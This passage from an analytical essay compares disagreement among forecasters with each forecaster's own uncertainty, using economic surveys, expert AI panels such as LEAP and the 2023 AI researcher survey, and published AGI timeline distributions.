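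Respondents' uncertainty depended mainly on who they were, since some gave wide distributions survey after survey and others gave narrow ones, whereas the amount of disagreement among them depended mainly on the date. Boero and colleagues found equally stable habits in Britain. The forecasters who were least sure about inflation next year were nearly always the least sure about growth three years ahead, but they were not consistently more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest. A panel's average uncertainty can therefore change just because a member who usually gives wide distributions leaves.

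Rich and Tracy also compared 1999–2007 with the more volatile years 2010–2017 and found no meaningful difference. This is evidence against the idea that the proxy works in calm times. It is weaker evidence against Boero and colleagues' view, because the comparison leaves out 2008 and 2009, when disagreement was most extreme.

A test of individual forecasters is also stricter than most users of the spread need. Someone who follows a panel's disagreement over time wants to know whether the group has become less sure, not whether members with unusual best guesses are less sure than their colleagues. But Abel and colleagues had already tested the group-level question on the European data and, according to Rich and Tracy, also found little support for disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty.

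The latest European surveys are another example of disagreement and uncertainty diverging. Using data up to the fourth quarter of 2025, the Banque de France describes the situation as "less disagreement but heightened uncertainty". An analyst who saw only the best guesses would have thought the outlook was becoming clearer.

### What disagreement can still predict

The studies so far test whether disagreement matches the uncertainty that forecasters state, but disagreement can also be tested by whether it helps predict outcomes. Krueger and Nolte (2016), in *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, use a whole panel's best guesses to predict the distribution of American economic outcomes, with only the information available at the time. *Disagreement, Uncertainty and the True Predictive Density* reports that distributions made from best guesses alone performed poorly, but that adding them to distributions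 based on past economic data gave significantly better predictions than the past data alone. The spread of best guesses thus contains some information about the range of outcomes, but is a poor substitute for it.

In a 2017 paper on European surveys from 1999 to 2014, Rich and Tracy found that respondents whose best guesses were far from everyone else's tended to make larger errors and to revise their forecasts more in the next survey. The width of a respondent's stated distribution did not predict the error of their best guess.

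A forecaster who makes a large individual error ends up far from the group and usually far from the truth. But the error that all forecasters shared seems to have been the larger problem. Rich and Tracy found that most of the variation in accuracy depended on the survey date, because in some quarters nearly everyone forecast badly.

### Best guesses away from the centre

All these comparisons assume that each best guess is the middle of the forecaster's own distribution. Engelberg and colleagues checked this assumption with 3,173 American forecasts that 116 people made between 1992 and 2004. The probabilities that forecasters give to intervals limit where their mean and median can be, without fixing either exactly. Suppose someone gives probabilities of 20%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the five one-point intervals between 0% and 5% inflation. The median must be between 2% and 3%. The mean must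 be between 1.8%, if all the probability is at the bottom of each interval, and 2.8%, if it is all at the top. A best guess of 1.5% would therefore be neither the mean nor the median.

Most best guesses fell within the limits, but many did not. Among growth forecasts made in the first quarter of the year, 17% could not have been the forecaster's mean, 25% the median and 15% the mode. The discrepancies were smaller by the fourth quarter, when most of the year was over and forecasters were surer of the result.

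Best guesses that could not have been the forecaster's mean were mostly optimistic. They were too high in 73% of the growth cases and too low in 94% of the inflation cases. Engelberg and colleagues don't know why. Reputation seems an unlikely motive because the survey is anonymous, and respondents don't see one another's answers before they reply. Some forecasters repeatedly gave guesses like these, so part of the disagreement in a panel may reflect lasting differences in how its members choose a number.

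The discrepancy also tended to be larger for people with wider distributions. If many forecasters report a more optimistic number when they are more uncertain, the panel's average will move away from what its members believe, and the spread of their forecasts won't necessarily widen.

A best guess can leave out a lot of information, as an unusual answer to the Bank of England's August 2010 survey shows. One respondent predicted that inflation would be 4.0% a year later, the highest best guess in the panel, and gave a 90% chance that it would be above 3%. Boero and colleagues fitted a normal curve to this person's probabilities, with a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Inflation turned out to be 4.7%. Both fitted figures depend heavily on the choice of curve, because the questionnaire had no intervals above 3% and the respondent could not say how the 90% was divided.

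A panel's average probabilities don't show whether its forecasters disagree or are each uncertain. Engelberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary pairs of forecasters. In the first pair, one forecaster is certain that growth will be between 2% and 3%, and the other is certain that it will be between 3% and 4%. In the second pair, both consider the two intervals equally likely. Each pair's average is 50% for each interval, so readers need the individual forecasts to tell the two cases apart.

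### How accurate were the stated distributions?

The comparisons so far judge the spread against the stated distributions, but those distributions have errors too. In their review of the evidence, Rich and Tracy report that Kenny and colleagues found the variances in the European survey too small, which suggests that forecasters were overconfident. Diebold and colleagues had found the same in the American survey in 1999. Clements later argued that American forecasters were overconfident about outcomes a year or more ahead but underconfident at short horizons. At longer horizons, then, the spread often understated the stated uncertainty, which was itself too low.

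Overconfidence has its greatest effect in the tails. Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 point when the real figure is 1.5, and both distributions are normal. High outcomes that the forecaster expects one time in twenty will happen about one time in seven, and those expected one time in a thousand will happen about one time in fifty.

Forecasters also did not reliably know when they were likely to be wrong. Abel and colleagues found little evidence in the European survey that the accuracy of forecasts was related to the uncertainty forecasters had stated. Clements reached a similar conclusion for the American survey.

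The questionnaires can also make people look more certain than they are. In early 2009, when the economy was shrinking rapidly, the lowest interval for growth in the European survey was "−1% or less". Many respondents put most of their probability in that interval because there was no lower one. Their uncertainty, calculated in the usual way, was therefore artificially low during the financial crisis, and Rich and Tracy left that quarter's growth forecasts out of their analysis.

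## How much of the uncertainty in AI surveys lies within each expert?

Two recent surveys about AI asked experts for more than their best guesses, which makes it possible to measure both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. In the first, on AI's abilities and use, the two were about equal. In the second, on the American economy, experts' own uncertainty made up 84% of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030, but a much smaller share of the variance in some forecasts for 2050.

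### A panel of 339 experts

The first survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and repeats about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They typically spent 44 minutes on a round of five or six questions.

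On many questions, the experts gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of their own probability distributions. For example, an expert asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030 might answer 10%, 18% and 30%. Prizes for accuracy are based on a scoring rule under which experts can expect to score best by stating the quantiles they actually believe.

Murphy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers. They used a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as dollars invested. They averaged the curves into a pooled distribution and used the law of total variance to split its variance. Across all questions with quantiles, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them.

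If disagreement accounts for 51% of the variance, the standard deviation of the experts' best guesses is about 71% of the full standard deviation (the square root of 0.51). This is approximate because the split uses the means of the fitted curves, while the best guesses are medians. An analyst with only the best guesses would therefore make the range about 30% too narrow. For some questions, readers can also use the published figures to compare the middle half of the best guesses with the middle half of the pooled distribution.

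| Forecast | Middle half of best guesses | Middle half of pooled distribution | Variance within forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9–30% | 7.3–34.6% | 53% |
| Driverless share of American ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 10–40% | 6.9–46.2% | 53% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of new drugs, 2040 | 10–50% | 8.4–53.8% | 48% |

The spread of the best guesses matches the middle of the pooled distribution fairly well, with an interquartile range only 12–24% narrower. The standard deviations differ by more, because experts with wide distributions add probability to the pool's tails without moving its quartiles much.

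The within-forecaster share also changes with the forecast horizon, though not always in the same direction. For work hours, the share fell from 65% in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts for 2030, while the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. For drug sales, the share rose from 41% for 2030 to 48% for 2040.

Some of the measured disagreement may come from different readings of a question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Another question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Someone who is sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" could answer 23% and still think it almost impossible that a majority will. The Forecasting Research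 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario, and the Institute revised the report after readers objected.

### Growth and work under three scenarios

The second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), questioned 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it. They gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for figures such as average economic growth over the five years to 2030, then gave new quantiles assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They also estimated the probability of this rapid scenario, which economists put at 14% on average.

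This design allows a finer split of the variance. Forecasters can be unsure which scenario will happen, or unsure what growth will be within a scenario, and they can disagree about either. Let $I$ be a forecaster picked at random, $R$ indicate whether progress is rapid, and $Y$ be growth. The total variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid R,I)]+E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid R,I]\mid R)]+E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid R]\mid I)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[E[Y\mid R]\mid I]).$$

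Karger and colleagues illustrate the formula with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. For both, the standard deviation of growth is 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. The table compares their shares of variance with those of the real experts for growth to 2030, listing the terms in the same order as the formula.

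| Source of variance | Two imaginary forecasters | All 121 experts |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16% |
| A forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 11% | 0.4% |

The imaginary forecasters are unsure about growth mostly because they don't know which scenario will happen, and their growth forecasts depend heavily on the scenario. The real experts expected the scenario to matter much less, so they would have been almost as unsure about growth even if they had known how fast AI would progress.

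The first and third rows add up to the share of the variance within forecasters, which is 84% for all the experts. The second and fourth rows add up to the share between forecasters. The same sums for other forecasts show how much these shares vary. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about 62% in the United States.

| Forecast | Group | Within forecasters | Between forecasters | Spread as a share of full standard deviation |
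|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income, 2030 | All experts | 91% | 9% | 31% |
| Growth, 2030 | All experts | 84% | 16% | 40% |
| Growth, 2050 | All experts | 73% | 27% | 52% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | All experts | 86% | 14% | 37% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | All experts | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | Economists | 60% | 40% | 63% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | AI experts | 38% | 62% | 79% |

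The last column is the square root of the between-forecaster share. For growth to 2030, the full standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, so a distribution built from the central forecasts alone would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If both distributions are normal and centred on 2.5%, the 80% range is 0.6% to 4.4% with the full uncertainty and 1.7% to 3.3% with the central forecasts alone. The chance that growth averages more than 5% is about one in 20 with the full uncertainty and one in 70,000 with the central forecasts alone.

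These percentages are slightly rough because the two disagreement rows don't sum exactly to the disagreement term in the ordinary law of total variance. For the imaginary pair, they total 14%, while the ordinary law gives 11%. As in LEAP, the gap also looks smaller when measured by quartiles than by standard deviations. The middle half of the economists' best guesses for 2030 runs from 2.0% to 3.0%, which is 55% as wide as the middle half of their pooled distribution, 1.6% to 3.4%.

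AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050 are the clearest exception. Disagreement between the experts was greater than their own uncertainty, and the standard deviation of their central forecasts alone was nearly four-fifths of the full standard deviation. Fewer than 40 people gave these forecasts, so a few unusual answers could have changed the result considerably.

Karger and colleagues use the four-way split to argue that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress. They were responding to Cunningham, who had concluded the opposite in 2025. The 0.4% in the table is weaker evidence for their view than it seems, because this term also depends on how much difference the experts expect the scenario to make. Economists' probabilities for rapid progress had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, or 0.1,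 and the rapid scenario added about one point to expected growth. Multiplying these gives 0.1, and squaring that gives 0.01, which is under half a percent of the total variance of 2.2. If the economists had all believed that rapid progress would add ten points, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed a hundred times as much variance.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different levels of AI ability within the same scenario. The split would count the resulting differences as disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

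### Why the two splits differ

The main reason seems to be that American growth has a long record, while most of LEAP's questions had no comparable one. The growth survey displayed that record beside the question, and most experts gave a figure close to recent growth. Their best guesses were therefore similar, though they knew that recessions and booms could move the result. When LEAP's survey began, driverless cars provided about 0.3% of American ride-hailing trips, and no AI-discovered drug was on sale. Experts had to judge how fast these numbers would rise, and their answers differed widely.

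A later comparison supports this explanation. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the economic survey, and 231 experts answered. The middle half of their best guesses for growth to 2030 ran from 2.2% to 3.1%, but the median expert's 10% and 90% quantiles were 0.6% and 5.1%. If both ranges came from normal curves, disagreement would account for about 13% of the total variance. The same panel's answers about AI had split evenly between uncertainty and disagreement.

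Disagreement among experts also accounts for more of the uncertainty at longer horizons. In the economic survey, its share rose from 16% for 2030 to 27% for 2050 in forecasts of growth, and from 14% to 52% in forecasts of labor force participation. Retirement and the business cycle largely determine how many people work over the next five years, but over 25 years experts can hold very different views of whether AI will replace workers.

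Karger and colleagues also removed answers from the same expert that contradicted one another. They had no quantiles for slow or moderate progress, so they worked out what each expert's other answers implied for those scenarios. Suppose an expert expects growth of 3% overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but gives a 20% chance to a rapid scenario with growth of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario contributes 0.2 × (2² + 3²) = 2.6 to the variance, but the expert's overall variance is only 1. The other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible.

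The paper's main text reports that 11–21% of economists' distributions failed this test, depending on the question, but its appendix shows about 6–16%. For AI experts, 10–30% of distributions failed. The test removes people whose overall distribution is too narrow for their views about rapid progress, so it probably makes the remaining experts look less certain than the whole group. The test could not be applied to LEAP, which had no scenario-specific quantiles.

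### What the fitted curves assume

In both surveys, the fitted curve determines the shape of the tails. LEAP's experts did not say how they would divide the lowest and highest quarters of their probability, which together make up half of it. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. The economic survey has no detail on the fifth of the probability that lies below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile.

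Karger and colleagues fitted normal curves to the growth forecasts. The median economist gave 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% as the three quantiles for 2030. These fit a normal curve exactly, but they fit a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom just as well. The chance that growth averages more than 7% is 0.006% under the normal curve and 0.8% under the Student's t, over a hundred times higher.

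The choice of curve also affects the variance split, because variance depends heavily on the tails. A heavy-tailed distribution has 2.3 times the variance of a normal one with the same quartiles. If LEAP's fitted curves understated each expert's variance by that factor, the true within-forecaster share would be 69% instead of 49%. An understatement that large would be extreme for percentages, which can't go above 100, but not for open-ended quantities such as investment. If the two distributions share the same 10% and 90% points instead, the factor is 1.8, which would raise the share for growth to 2030 only from 84% to 91%.

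Before calculating the pooled variance in the economic survey, Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate it. Some experts had forecast growth well above the cap. The cap makes the variance split more stable, but the pooled distribution can't show how likely the experts thought growth of 15% or 20% was.

### Early results from mathematics

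A few of LEAP's forecasts can already be compared with outcomes. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Experts forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on the first three of its four tiers. The best score when they answered was 19%. The last column of the table gives the medians of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles, which roughly show a typical expert's range.

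| By the end of | Median best guess | Middle half of best guesses | Typical expert's own middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 23–41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 38–70% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 52–93% |

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best single run had reached 29% by October 2025. That score is inside both ranges for the year. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, which suggested that scores could rise quickly.

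Progress in 2026 was much faster than most of the panel had expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in September on the mathematics index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, whose problems are meant to take experts weeks or months. It should therefore also solve nearly all the problems in the easier tiers. Its score on those would be far above both middle ranges for the end of 2027, more than a year early, and probably above most best guesses for 2030.

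The official result may differ a little because LEAP's rules require the problems as they stood in April 2025, and Epoch AI has since replaced some of its material. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes a correction to a public sample problem. The question had been misprinted, and several models had correctly answered the misprinted version. If the original set contains similar mistakes, even a perfect model could score below 100%.

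The pooled distribution would have made the 2026 result less surprising, though still unlikely. A normal curve fitted to the middle half of the best guesses for 2027 has a standard deviation of about 21 points and gives roughly a 5% chance of a score above 90%. A beta curve fitted to the typical expert's quartiles has about the same width and gives a 4% chance. Combining the variance between experts with the typical expert's own variance raises the standard deviation to 30 points and the chance to about 12%.

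Another LEAP question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Six were still open when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

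The rules for this forecast require a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If the solvers are people who had help from AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and could probably not have been done without AI. If the Institute has made no such report by the end of 2027, the official answer for that date will be "No", even if a proof exists.

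Experts gave a single probability for this question, without quantiles, so the variance split does not apply. A "Yes" for 2027 would not prove that someone who gave 10% was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten.

### How little these results prove

The mathematics results are weak evidence about the panel's calibration because they largely share a cause. AI became much better at mathematics than most experts expected, which raised benchmark scores and improved its chances of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The outcomes for the three FrontierMath dates are even more closely linked, since a 2026 score that exceeds the forecast for 2030 also exceeds the forecast for 2027. As with forecasters who share an error, ten such outcomes may provide little more evidence than one independent outcome.

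Judging an expert's calibration takes many questions, even when the outcomes are independent. A calibrated expert's middle half, the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, should contain the result only half the time, so one result above it is very weak evidence of overconfidence. With ten independent questions, a calibrated expert would have a 17% chance of seeing three or fewer results fall inside. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain only 30% of results would have a 35% chance of seeing at least four fall inside. The mathematics results also attract attention because they were so surprising, so a fair test would include LEAP's more routine questions about electricity and employment.

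An earlier tournament on long-term risks provides a larger record, with 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that subject experts and forecasters with strong past records were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Errors shared across questions on the same subject would produce this pattern, so many questions about AI can still amount to only a few independent tests.

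Asking experts the same question again is another way to check, before the outcome is known, whether their distributions are wide enough. If they are, experts' new best guesses should rarely fall far outside the ranges they gave earlier. In its eighth round, LEAP repeated a question from its first round for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, and there will be no measured outcome to compare with the forecasts.

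## What do published ranges for the arrival of advanced AI leave out?

A date range for the arrival of advanced AI may cover many people's best guesses, the dates one person considers possible, or the typical answers of a group. A range of best guesses leaves out each person's own uncertainty, and a range of typical answers leaves out disagreement within the group. People debating these dates often compare the ranges as if they measured the same thing.

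Many of the forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The exact definition varies by survey.

### Safety leaders and the missing late tail

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, asked people due to attend when they expected AGI to arrive. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented. AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers chose to use it. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them between 2027 and 2045.

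Respondents could also give the year by which they thought AGI had a 25% chance of arriving, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030. About a quarter of the best guesses were 2031 or earlier, so on the early side the spread of best guesses is a fair guide to what a typical respondent believed. But the organisers did not ask for a 75% or 90% year, so the survey has no information about how late respondents thought AGI might arrive.

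The same two early quantiles can fit distributions with very different late tails. Measured from the start of 2026, the typical respondent's answers are waits of four and seven years. A normal curve through these points has a standard deviation of 4.4 years, while a lognormal curve through them has the same median but a much longer late tail. The last row of the table also includes disagreement among respondents, with the middle half of their best guesses ranging from five to ten years.

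| Curve | 90% year | Chance of AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fitted to the spread of best guesses | 2038 | 0.1% |
| Normal, fitted to a typical respondent's two answers | 2039 | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, fitted to the same two answers | 2046 | 11% |
| Lognormal, with disagreement added | 2050 | 15% |

The second and third rows fit the survey equally well, but the lognormal curve gives AGI after 2045 over thirty times the probability that the normal curve does. The normal curve is less believable because it puts about 6% of the probability on dates before the survey. The true tail could be even longer than the lognormal one, because someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of no AGI this century could have given the same two answers.

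The definition made the dates later than they would have been for office work alone, as several respondents noted. One estimated that the answers would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only jobs done on a computer. Respondents may also have disagreed about how hard it is to automate the work of builders and barbers, which would widen the spread even if they agreed about AI's mental abilities.

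The choice of respondents probably made the dates earlier and the spread narrower. One reader of the results pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to work on AI safety, so they are less likely to become leaders in the field. Another complained that the guests came mostly from one cluster of opinion, which might represent 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser thought this selection fair for an event about existential risk, but the range of 2031 to 2036 still describes this group's opinions, not those of AI experts in general.

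### One person's beliefs and many people's medians

Another reader agreed that the survey made AGI's arrival look less uncertain than it is, and cited two much wider ranges from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave artificial superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's years were 2028 and 2165. These ranges are 168 and 137 years wide, while the middle half of the safety leaders' answers spanned five years.

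Somebody replied that one distribution shows a single person's beliefs and the other shows many people's medians, and the first reader accepted the point. The 168 years measure uncertainty within a forecaster and the five years measure disagreement between forecasters, so both figures could be correct for the same group of people.

The comparison is also flawed because it sets the middle 80% of one distribution against the middle 50% of the other, and because the two distributions cover different events. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than automating 90% of jobs, at least for mental work.

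Their best guesses make a better comparison with the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. These medians are about four years apart, not much different from the spread among the safety leaders. Yet the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to after 2050. We can't tell whether the 59 leaders' distributions were as wide as this, but their close agreement on a median isn't evidence that they were narrower.

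Such distributions stretch so far on the late side partly because computing power and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later decades, as the AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader's question. If AGI does not arrive while both are growing fast, each further step takes longer, so the same uncertainty about the number of steps covers many more years.

Newspapers made a different mistake with the same forecasts. The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, but some reporters treated it as a confident prediction. Several newspapers later compared this mode with the date that the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median value, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Neither comparison shows how far a forecast has moved. When a distribution has a long late tail, its median is later than its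 mode even if the forecaster hasn't changed his mind. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

### What researchers answered in 2023

A much larger and older survey makes it possible to compare medians with medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The answers are now useful mainly as history, but they include the late quantiles that the 2026 survey lacks.

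Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when every occupation would be automated. Half of each group gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published these answers without any curve-fitting. The table shows them in years from the survey, with the middle 70% of respondents between the two outer columns.

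| Event | Chance | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Every task | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Every task | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Every occupation | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Every occupation | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Every occupation | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

For tasks, the median column gives a typical respondent's own range, 5 to 50 years, and the 50% row gives the range of best guesses across respondents, 7 to 50 years. The two ranges are about equally wide, although the first covers 80% of a distribution and the second only 70% of the respondents. If both were lognormal, disagreement would account for about 53% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, close to its share in LEAP's first rounds. An analyst who had only the best guesses would have underestimated the standard deviation on that scale by about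 a quarter.

For occupations, the best guesses were far more spread out than a typical respondent's own range, which ran only from 40 to 100 years. By the same calculation, disagreement accounts for about 90% of the variance. This figure is rough because the median 10% answer and the median 90% answer may come from different people, but it suggests that a spread of best guesses can contain nearly all of the uncertainty that respondents express. I have avoided variances measured in years because a few extreme answers raised the mean of the 50% years for occupations to 784,000 years.

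The respondents' dates also depended heavily on the form of the question. The other half of the sample received fixed years and gave probabilities. Their median probability that machines would do every task within 20 years was 30%, while the people who supplied years put a 50% chance at 20 years. In the fitted curves of Grace and colleagues, a 50% chance was 34 years away for those who gave probabilities and 17 years away for those who gave years. The researchers assigned the two forms at random, so a difference in expertise can't explain the gap.

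Neither half's answers alone would show this effect, because each person saw only one form of the question. A survey that uses a single form, like the one of safety leaders, could be off by a similar factor without the spread of its answers showing it. The leaders gave years for fixed probabilities, the form that produced earlier dates in 2023.

The choice between tasks and occupations mattered even more. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ by 69 years. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four specific jobs and tried to name one of the last jobs machines would take over, which may have made full automation seem harder. Adamczewski found that six of the seven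 articles that cited either date gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

Adamczewski acknowledges that "disagreement" may be the wrong word for some of the spread. If rewording a question can move a researcher's answer by decades, it may be more accurate to call expert opinion unstable. Pooling the answers is still reasonable, but part of the spread then reflects how people respond to questionnaires rather than what they know about AI.

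The narrow band around the average curve in the published graph is also easy to misread. It is only a 95% confidence interval for that average. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. The confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was due to the larger sample rather than researchers' predictions converging.

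The middle half of the safety leaders' best guesses for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. For the 2023 survey, the reader put the middle half at about 2045 to some time after 2120, with tasks and occupations combined. Another participant in the discussion thought the wording explained most of this difference, since "more than 90% of roles" is a more practical target than "all". The reader thought the difference in respondents mattered more. AI had also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. Because the wording, the respondents and the state of AI all changed at once, comparing the two surveys can't show which mattered most, though the 69-year gap shows that wording alone can have an effect this large.

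### LEAP's dates and the missing disagreement

LEAP, the expert panel from the previous section, asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event to forecast was more than half of LEAP's own panellists agreeing that such a system exists.

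The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Each year is the median of the experts' answers for that probability. These years show a typical expert's own uncertainty, including the chance of a late arrival, but not how much the experts disagreed with one another. The median 50% year would be 2050 if every expert had answered 2050, but it could also be 2050 if half had answered 2035 and half 2065.

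How much the ranges leave out depends on how much the experts disagreed. In LEAP's first rounds, disagreement made up about half of the total variance. If the same were true here and the curves were roughly normal, including disagreement would widen the middle half from 26 years to about 37. But that share came from other questions, and the 2023 survey shows how much it can vary between questions.

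These dates also assume that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For an expert with the median answer to every question, the chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 60%. This expert's chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, about seven years after the headline date. The range of 2039 to 2065 leaves out the remaining 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100.

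The panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. Both 2047 and the experts' 2050 are well over a decade later than the safety leaders' 2033, even though the leaders' definition included manual jobs. Some of the gap may come from LEAP's requirement that AI succeed in every non-physical occupation, and some from the time a majority of the panel might take to agree that AGI had arrived. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences in who answered.

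### Should timelines be broad?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad AI timelines rather than short or long ones. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree are closer to the truth, though they should be closer about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no individual is in a good position to judge the evidence and rules of thumb they use.

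Ord adds that the experts are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and in the distribution that Ord discusses, 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. The distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks a reader who heard only that the median was four years away would take it to mean between three and five years.

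Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and the middle 80% of the forecast distribution runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. A critic objected that such milestones are vague and could come years apart. Ord agreed but replied that precise definitions also have drawbacks. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs may depend on the hardest 1%, which has little to do with how long people have to prepare.

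Following Ord's advice brings disagreement into each forecaster's own distribution. If all forecasters had already widened their distributions to cover the others' views, adding the spread of best guesses when pooling them would count the disagreement twice. But forecasters may not publish the widened versions. One who replied to Ord usually states probabilities close to a personal view, with little deference to others, so that people don't end up copying one another. After deferring, this forecaster's distribution is a bit wider and has a later median. Published distributions that mostly reflect personal views still need the disagreement added.

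The same forecaster accepted that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on short ones. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that near-term plans can assume a world that has changed less, and that early arrival seems more dangerous. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

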